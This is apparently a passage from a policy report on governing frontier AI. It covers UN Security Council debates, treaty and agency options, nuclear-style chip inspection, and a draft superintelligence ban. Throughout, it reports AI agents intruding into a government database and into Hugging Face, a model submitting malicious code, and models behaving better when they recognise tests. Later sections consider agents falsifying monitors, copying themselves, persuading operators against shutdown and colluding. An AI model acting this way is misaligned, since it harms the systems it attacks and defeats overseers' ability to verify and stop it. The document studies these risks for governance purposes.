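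Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped negotiate both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to materially change anything at the UN in the short run. The only scheduled chance to give the panel and the Dialogue "more teeth" is a review in 2027 or 2028. States can propose Assembly resolutions at any time, as the United States and China each did on AI in 2024, but those resolutions would also be only recommendations.

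### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the Council did not hold its first formal meeting on AI until July 2023, under a British presidency, and held its second in December 2024, under an American one. South Korea organised a third in September 2025. Speakers there worried mostly about misuse and weapons, and called AI a "double-edged sword", in the words of the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

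France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable systems and the possible loss of human control. France's legal reasoning, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), was that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

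Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complains that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then say they are locked in a race. "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could," he told the ambassadors. "They can." This is a fair answer to companies that share a government, because licensing could slow them all at once. It is less convincing for companies under rival governments, which face the two-state game described at the start of the discussion.

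The three executives who spoke wanted different things from governments. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the most detailed account of their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capability and risk, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings.

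Dario Amodei of Anthropic began by proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of incidents that matter to global security, and systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Verification is the most significant proposal from either executive.

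Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full traces of what their agents do, possibly as a legal requirement. Delangue also warned against fear-based stories about AI and argued that the greatest danger is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. As a remedy, Delangue proposed more open-source AI, which would spread control more widely but make it impossible to recall models after their release.

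Among governments, Britain came closest to endorsing the executives' view. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Miliband wants a single set of global standards, but plans to pursue it through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

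China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and a larger voice for developing countries. Fu also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to take sides. This was presumably aimed at American export controls, and it suggests what China would want in return for its vote. Russia accepted that people must control AI but wanted each state to decide how. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) adds that Russia insisted on a consensus-based dialogue between governments.

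### The American case against global governance

The United States disagreed with nearly all of this. Its representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". In 2025 Kratsios had told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 22 September 2026, the day before the meeting, President Trump praised AI as "superintelligence", apparently in the wide American sense, and said the United States would reject efforts to control it.

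American officials have given several reasons. Trump gave most weight to the race with China, which the United States intends to win. Kratsios added that allies and partners would do better to share in the benefits of American AI. In 2025 he also argued that a good future with AI depends on sovereign nations and free citizens, not bureaucratic management. When the United States voted against the panel's members in February, its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies.

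The last argument has some force against an agency in which every state has one vote. Most UN members are not frontier AI powers, many are not democracies, and a majority could write rules that slow American companies but have no effect on anyone who ignores the rules. The argument is much weaker against the Security Council, where the United States can veto any binding resolution.

The offer of shared benefits may well attract countries that want cheap, capable AI. But a country that imports an American agent also imports its flaws, and has no say in how the developer tests it. The race is a reason to reject one-sided rules, but not rules that both countries follow and can verify. Washington seems to accept this in practice. Before Xi Jinping's visit that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a mechanism to notify each other of AI incidents, and the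 Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China deal on the subject.

So the American position leaves room for bargains with a rival but rules out a standing institution that could make decisions about American companies. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a warning about where talks might lead that still allows American diplomats to attend them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) similarly finds that the United States, despite its criticism of the UN, does not seem ready to leave it altogether.

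Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common evaluation methods, and eventually a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He did not specify its legal form. The Charter offers two main routes to such a framework.

### A Council resolution on the model of Resolution 1540

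In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and smugglers. Most Chapter VII resolutions concern a particular country or conflict, but this one worked like a law, giving every state permanent duties whether or not it had signed the relevant treaties. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws to prevent this, and control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls. States report to a committee of the Council's 15 members.

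An AI version could require every state to license the training and running of models above a capability threshold, to make developers protect the weights, and to make data centres verify their customers and disconnect dangerous agents on request. It would go through roughly these steps.

1. A member of the Council circulates a draft, and the five permanent members negotiate over it, probably in private.
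2. The Council determines that uncontrolled AI threatens international peace. The Charter leaves this judgement to the Council, which in 2014 used it to call the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security.
3. Nine members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against.
4. All 193 states write the duties into their own law and report to a committee.

The third step is the obvious obstacle. The table takes each permanent member's stated position and infers what it would object to.

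| Permanent member | Position in September 2026 | Likely objection to a draft |
|---|---|---|
| France | Common rules under the UN and a global mechanism | Few |
| United Kingdom | One set of global standards | Few |
| China | The UN as main channel; no exclusive blocs | Export controls that could justify denying it chips |
| Russia | Controls that each state decides for itself | A committee with powers to investigate |
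| United States | No new governance structures | Duties on its own developers |

None of these objections necessarily rules out an AI version of Resolution 1540. That resolution left the controls to national governments, which is what Russia says it wants, and created a committee without inspectors. President George W. Bush, though sceptical of the UN, proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Security Council adopted it unanimously seven months later. He wanted to make other countries close gaps through which terrorists might attack the United States, and a future American president could support an AI version for the same reason.

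However, the easiest text to pass, one modelled on Resolution 1540, would miss the main danger. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That wording would cover a criminal who runs stolen weights, but arguably not OpenAI, which was a lawful company running a lawful test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It would not cover a government's own programme either. The permanent members could agree on 1540 partly because it did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. The same exception for AI would exempt most of the places where superintelligence is likely to appear first.

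Even if the text covered licensed developers, the Council would still need a definition of dangerous AI. Resolution 1540 could rely on existing treaties covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on inspectorates for the first two. AI has no comparable treaties or inspectorates. A threshold written into the resolution would soon be out of date, and changing it would require another vote that any permanent member could block. The Council could leave updates to its committee, but such committees normally work by consensus, so any of the 15 members could block a change, instead of only the five permanent ones.

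Compliance would be uneven too. Resolution 1540 gave states six months to file a first report, and after two years about a third still had not. Small states often lacked the staff to draft the laws it required. Such gaps were tolerable in a slow campaign against smuggling, but an escaped agent needs only one country with big data centres and no working controls. Funding and technical help could close some of the gaps, and would cost little compared with the data centres.

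The resolution could legally bind the frontier states, where enforcement matters most, but the Council could enforce it only against other states. If the committee found that the United States or China was not controlling its own developers, any penalty would need a new decision, which that country could veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII.

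### A new specialised agency

Founding an agency avoids the veto, because no permanent member can block any of the steps on its own. The Assembly could call a conference by majority vote, or interested governments could call one themselves, perhaps in response to a Nordic-led group's 2026 appeal for a new institution. The conference would write a treaty setting out the agency's powers, which would enter into force once enough states had ratified it. The agency would then sign an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, with the Assembly's approval.

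An agency could also keep thresholds up to date. The International Civil Aviation Organization's governing council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that can't comply has to notify the others. An AI agency with the same procedure could revise its tests every few months without a new treaty. It could employ engineers, train national regulators and run an incident register, none of which the Security Council is equipped to do.

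The weakness of an AI agency is that states don't have to join, and those that stay out owe it nothing. If the United States stayed out, the agency would have no rights over American developers. Recent signs of US willingness to join are poor. GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump ordered the government to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN entities, in addition to moves away from the WHO and UNESCO. The president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, although Congress can authorise membership of an organisation by ordinary law, as it did for the WHO in 1948.

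Negotiators could try to ensure that the important states join before the agency opens. The founding treaty of what is now the International Maritime Organization needed 21 ratifications, including seven from states with at least a million tons of shipping each. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that together hold, say, three-quarters of the world's AI compute. But the United States could then keep the agency from ever opening by not ratifying. The treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and it has been pending since 1996. Without such a clause, an AI agency could open quickly but have authority over almost no frontier models.

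The agency might still be worth opening without the largest developers if it controlled something they wanted. Its members could agree to buy AI services only from companies that accept its tests, which would give a developer in a non-member state a commercial reason to comply. This depends on the members being a large enough market and being willing to go without the best models in the meantime, which I expect few finance ministries would accept.

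### Too slow and too divided?

The UN's record on acting quickly is mixed, though the usual objection to all of these plans is that it is too slow. The Stimson Center, a think tank, observes that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams.

| UN action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Council orders all states to stop financing terrorism after 11 September 2001 | 17 days |
| Scientific panel publishes its brief after the Hugging Face intrusion ends | 10 weeks |
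| Resolution 1540, from Bush's proposal to adoption | 7 months |
| From the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue | 22 months |
| Nuclear energy agency, from Eisenhower's proposal to its statute's entry into force | 3 years 7 months |
| Maritime organisation, from treaty to entry into force | 10 years |

Even the fastest of these, at 17 days, is too slow to stop an agent, though most parliaments would take longer to write rules. The Council moved that fast because the permanent members all felt threatened and wanted the same thing. The slow cases needed dozens of governments to ratify a treaty, and agreement at the UN could not replace ratification. If a conference on an AI agency opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the nuclear agency, the treaty would enter into force in August 2030, but Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance of superintelligence before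 2028.

Division is the more serious part of the objection, and the UN's finances make it worse. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) points to recurrent financial shortfalls and to the UN's irrelevance in some major crises. *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) argues that Washington is pulling the organisation apart by supporting some of its functions and letting others wither. A new AI body would compete for money from the start with existing UN bodies that are already short of it.

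Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, is more optimistic and suggests that the spread of power among many states may help the UN overcome old barriers to its security role. That may be right about wars, but it applies less well to frontier AI because most of the leading developers are in two countries, both of which have a Security Council veto.

Defenders of the UN reply that no other forum includes the countries without frontier developers. These countries have an obvious interest in the outcome and are aware of it. At the Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Nighat Dad, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, concedes that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments, but thinks the UN can at least make sure that the rest of the world is more than a place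 where they compete.

This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. A joint pause needs the agreement of the states that could break it, and 180 more signatures add little if the United States and China refuse. Broad membership matters more for finding and stopping an escaped agent, which may be running anywhere and whose victims may be the first to notice it. Friederike Schüür, a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders and suggested shared monitoring of AI incidents, so that each country would not have to build its own system. The Assembly could set up a voluntary register without a treaty or American consent. American companies could choose not to report to it, but a state whose hospital or ministry had been attacked could still file a report.

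A binding rule for every country would probably have to start with the United States and China agreeing on limits for themselves, which reverses the UN's usual order. The Security Council could then extend those limits to everyone in weeks, but other states would have reason to complain that they had no part in writing them. India and others made the same complaint about Resolution 1540 in 2004. Giving the Council's elected members a real role in the drafting would answer some of this complaint, and they could insist on that role because seven of them can block a text.

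## Nuclear inspection as a model for inspecting AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. People who propose such limits often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and in mid-2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

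### How safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors compare each building with the declared design, because a state could remove material through a pipe or door that the design leaves out.

The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material, as a shop does with its stock. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If only 507 kg are there, someone may have taken 3 kg, or the measurements may be slightly off. An error of 1% on the 700 kg the plant handled would be 7 kg, so the accounts can show a worrying gap even when nobody has taken anything.

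Inspectors judge such gaps against the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The table lists these amounts alongside the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The last column gives the standard goals for detecting a removal, from the 2001 edition of the glossary.

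| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

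The goals roughly follow the conversion times, except for metal, where a monthly check could come weeks too late. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a seal is intact and the camera shows nobody entering, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. They can also check a sample. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state has to empty four of them to get 8 kg. Assuming a check always exposes an empty container, inspectors who open 44 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one, while those who open six have a 22% chance. The IAEA's standard "high" and "low" detection probabilities are 90% and 20%.

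Inspectors cannot force entry to a site. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how they instead report a breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board can formally find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The statute also reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, a rule that an AI agency could copy to attract the states with frontier AI developers.

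### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The system's worst failure was in Iraq. Inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites regularly in the 1980s and found no breach. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, largely at undeclared sites. The accounts had been of little use because they covered only what Iraq declared.

In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states provide more information and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. This lets inspectors check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. By mid-2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states.

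Detection worked much better in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the site with cloths, and laboratory analysis of the particles indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. But North Korea refused further access, the Security Council only called on it to comply, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

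In Iran, inspectors have lost access to the most important sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared locations. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel started bombing on 13 June, and the IAEA stopped its verification in Iran (IAEA, 2025). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

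Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the agency has been unable to verify it since the attacks, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports.

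The Board reported Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, almost 15 months after finding the breach. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers concrete action unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. The Council met in October, but Agence France-Presse's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic. By mid-November, the only inspections of the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

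Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. Governments would have similar worries about AI inspections, because an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

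### From uranium to chips

In most proposals, advanced chips take the place of fissile material. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of them, and unlike the model's weights, they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and facilities | Declare chips, data centres and large training runs | Many chips already sold have no known owner |
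| Balance the stocks of material | Balance the chips made, installed and scrapped, and the hours they work | Computing leaves no residue to weigh |
| Seals and cameras | Sealed racks, cameras, power and network meters | Hard to tell permitted from forbidden work |
| Check a sample of containers | Re-run a sample of the declared work | Exposes code and data |
| Visit undeclared sites | Visit suspected data centres at short notice | Small ones look like ordinary buildings |
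| Refer a breach to the Security Council | The same, through an AI agency's board | Vetoes and months of delay |

A gap in monitoring would do more lasting damage in AI inspection than in nuclear inspection. Inspectors who return to Iran can weigh whatever uranium they find, but inspectors who returned to a data centre after 17 months might find every chip in place and still not know what the chips had computed in the meantime.

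Accounting errors matter too. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips, and the developer's records account for 95% of those hours, the rest amount to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it may be enough to give an existing model a dangerous new skill.

There is also no fixed significant quantity of chips. An H100 running at a typical 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the frontier in early 2025, in 29 days. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, 10,000 chips could match that result in the same time two years later, and 1,000 chips could match it after four years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink like this, so the IAEA can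 use the same table of significant quantities for decades.

### What inspectors could check now

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the methods in eight proposals for policing AI chips. They think inspectors could control the chips they know about and track new ones from the factory. Hidden chips are the bigger problem, and they get harder to find as the number needed for a violation falls.

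A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site look like those on a hotel or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. These detection limits come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limits apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

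Chips could also help to prove where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it faster. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a machine closer to the server. Nvidia had built optional location software by the end of 2025.

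Checking what chips do is harder than checking where they are. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of a developer's declared work to confirm that it happened as stated. Random sampling keeps the amount of re-running manageable. If a developer divides a month's work into 1,000 parts and falsifies 40, inspectors who re-run 55 at random have about a 90% chance of catching at least one falsified part. Scher and Thiergart would also let inspectors ignore sites with too few chips for a large training run, but they warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run across several small sites.

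Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the most promising technologies. The methods are at roughly these stages:

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use, though not for an AI treaty | Satellite searches for large data centres; tracing owners through sales records; the visits, seals and cameras of nuclear inspection |
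| Prototypes and small trials | Location checks by signal delay; re-running samples of training; recognising a chip's work from power and network measurements |
| Proposals | A complete international chip register; chips that stop without a renewed licence; chips that enforce treaty limits themselves |

An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors working on site. That would be expensive and intrusive, but nuclear inspectors already know how to do much of the work.

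### When inspection deters

Inspection deters a government from cheating if it expects to lose by doing so. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating and S the penalty for getting caught, and assume that detection also cancels the gain. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, a government that cheats can expect a payoff of (1 − p)G − pS, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + S).

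In the earlier two-state game, G is 1 and S is 2, so the threshold is again one third. At the IAEA's high detection probability of 90%, inspection deters as long as the gain is less than nine times the penalty. At the low probability of 20%, the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter.

Late detection changes the result because a state may keep what it has already gained. If only a fraction q of detections come in time to cancel the gain, a cheating state's expected net gain is G − pqG − pS. Inspection then deters cheating only if p is greater than G/(qG + S). The table shows this threshold.

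| Gain | Penalty | All detections in time | Half in time | None in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% | Impossible |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | Impossible | Impossible |

The bottom row is the most worrying for superintelligence. A state that expects a decisive military advantage has a very large G. It may also expect a small S, since other states would struggle to punish it once it had won. The threat of a penalty may then fail to deter it, even if inspectors are certain to detect the violation.

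Inspectors are less likely to catch a secret programme that finishes quickly. If they visit monthly, with an independent 20% chance of detection each time, they have a 93% chance of catching it within a year but only 49% within three months. If automated researchers reduce the time a cheat needs from a year to three months, the same inspectors become much less useful. A government that fears losing control of its own system would expect to gain less from cheating, so weaker inspection might be enough to deter it.

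More sensitive tests would help only partly, because they produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5% in its statistical tests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even if none of them were breaking the rules, one round of tests at the 5% rate would raise about 17 to 66 alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, and any real cheat could keep working in the meantime.

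### Where the analogy breaks down

Chip inspection is much better at preventing the training of a dangerous model than at finding a stolen one. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at four bits each. An escaped agent could therefore run on one server in an ordinary office building. Satellites start to miss data centres when they have fewer than around 10,000 chips, or 1,250 such servers.

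Civilian use also makes AI harder to inspect than nuclear material. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, so a stockpile enriched to 60% is suspicious in itself. AI chips have no comparable threshold, because the same chips can serve a company's customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. Inspectors have to examine what the chips are computing to tell the difference.

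AI inspectors would examine work that belongs largely to private companies, whose methods are worth billions to competitors. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and an AI inspectorate would need at least as strict a rule. Governments could require AI companies to admit inspectors, as they already require private nuclear operators to do. A bigger difference from nuclear inspection is that AI inspectors would most need access to the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require full safeguards in either country, because both are among the five nuclear-armed states it recognises.

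Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult". Cold War arms control treaties are a better precedent here than the IAEA. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and confirmed the destruction of a whole class of weapons. But missiles are large and had no civilian users to protect.

How dangerous an AI model is also depends on software. A better training method or a better set of agent tools can make an existing model dangerous without any new chips, whereas a new idea alone can't make uranium more enriched.

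Defenders of chip inspection reply that advanced chips are scarcer and easier to trace than uranium, which many countries can mine. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors watched these few factories, a hidden stock of chips could not easily grow, and the hidden chips would age while newer ones went to monitored sites.

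This reply is strong for chips not yet made, but weaker for those already sold. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but around a million may stay unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to its factories. A chip register would be most useful if governments started it before they agreed on any limits, because every unrecorded sale adds to the stock that inspectors may never find.

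### Why testing a model is weaker evidence

Inspectors can learn what a developer could build by counting its chips, but they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. The results of those tests are much less certain than a measurement of a piece of plutonium's weight.

A good scale gives nearly the same reading every time, with a known margin of error, but an AI model's test score depends on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. Breaking into a computer during a test proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it in a form the testers haven't found the right way to bring out.

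Even a perfect test record leaves much doubt about how reliable a model is. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Inspecting an AI model by testing it is less reliable if the model can recognise the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Tests may therefore understate how often a model behaves badly outside them.

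The UK AI Security Institute met a similar problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During an earlier test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer or better at spotting tests, and the attack rate alone does not show which. Awareness of tests does not fully explain the behavior, however, since Mythos 5 did not attack less when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

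Inspectors could make tests more realistic by copying situations from a model's ordinary work or by hiding tests among real tasks. Both would help for a while, but a more capable model can notice smaller differences between a test and real work. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem because plutonium cannot learn to recognize an inspection.

### When the system outmatches its inspectors

Inspectors of a superintelligent system would have to rely on physical facts that greater intelligence does not change, such as the number of chips in a building, the power they draw and whether a cable connects them to the outside. This is because inspectors could not rely on the system's answers or good behaviour, and might not understand the code it wrote. An agent that can break into a company's servers may also be able to falsify readings from a networked camera or meter, so inspectors would need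 simple devices without a network connection, preferably with each side bringing its own.

Mathematical proofs are another possible source of trust. A small program can check a proof that no person could have found, and people can examine that program in advance. Such a proof could show, for example, that monitoring software has no flaw of a particular kind, but it could not show that an agent is harmless, because nobody knows how to define "harmless" mathematically.

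Inspectors could also use older, weaker models to examine a stronger one, or have models from rival countries check each other. A weaker model may miss the same problems human inspectors would. Rival models might be more useful, since each government would want its model to expose problems in the other's, but models trained on similar data could overlook the same problems or cooperate with each other.

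Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down the whole facility as a last resort, which is possible from a single point once all the chips are in monitored buildings. This works only if the agent has not already copied itself elsewhere and the facility's operators are willing to shut it down. A superintelligent agent might have persuaded them not to. The safest time for inspectors to order a halt is therefore before training finishes, while they are still dealing mainly with chips and people.

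## A draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence

To halt training early, inspectors need a rule for which training to halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a ban in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The proposal also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues, 2026).

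The agreement would stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for that before it exists, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even if they only wanted a better translation program. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what a developer intended, but the rule depends heavily on setting the limits correctly.

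### Two governments, each with a veto

Any state may join the agreement, but an Executive Council controls it. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, which the drafters expect to persuade or pressure nearly all other states into joining. The Council sets policy and the budget, and can admit new members. It acts only by consensus, so either government can block a decision, and parties outside the Council have no vote.

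A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors their use and tests models. The Council appoints its director-general for four years. In an emergency the director-general can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council confirms it. Either government can therefore restore the looser limit by withholding confirmation. Keeping the tighter limit until both governments agreed to relax it would be safer.

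The Council must also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once it does, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by relying on each government's spies and satellites. The parties promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites, and the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments.

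Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is a further complication because China claims the island. The drafters suggest a side arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

### The training limits

The agreement sets three thresholds, which the Technical Body can change if neither government objects.

| Name in the text | Level | What happens above it |
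|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | A developer must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | States must ban further training of an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | States must ban the training run |

Post-training is any training after a model's initial training. For models older than the agreement, all new training counts as post-training. The draft needs this rule because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had open weights, so governments could not stop people from running them but could try to stop large modifications.

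The ban starts well below the current frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do rather than training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to show its code and data to the Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body can allow exceptions, even above the Strict Threshold, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

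### The 16-chip line

States must register every "covered chip cluster", a group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners may keep their chips, but only in declared buildings that inspectors can visit and monitor, using the methods described for nuclear-style inspection.

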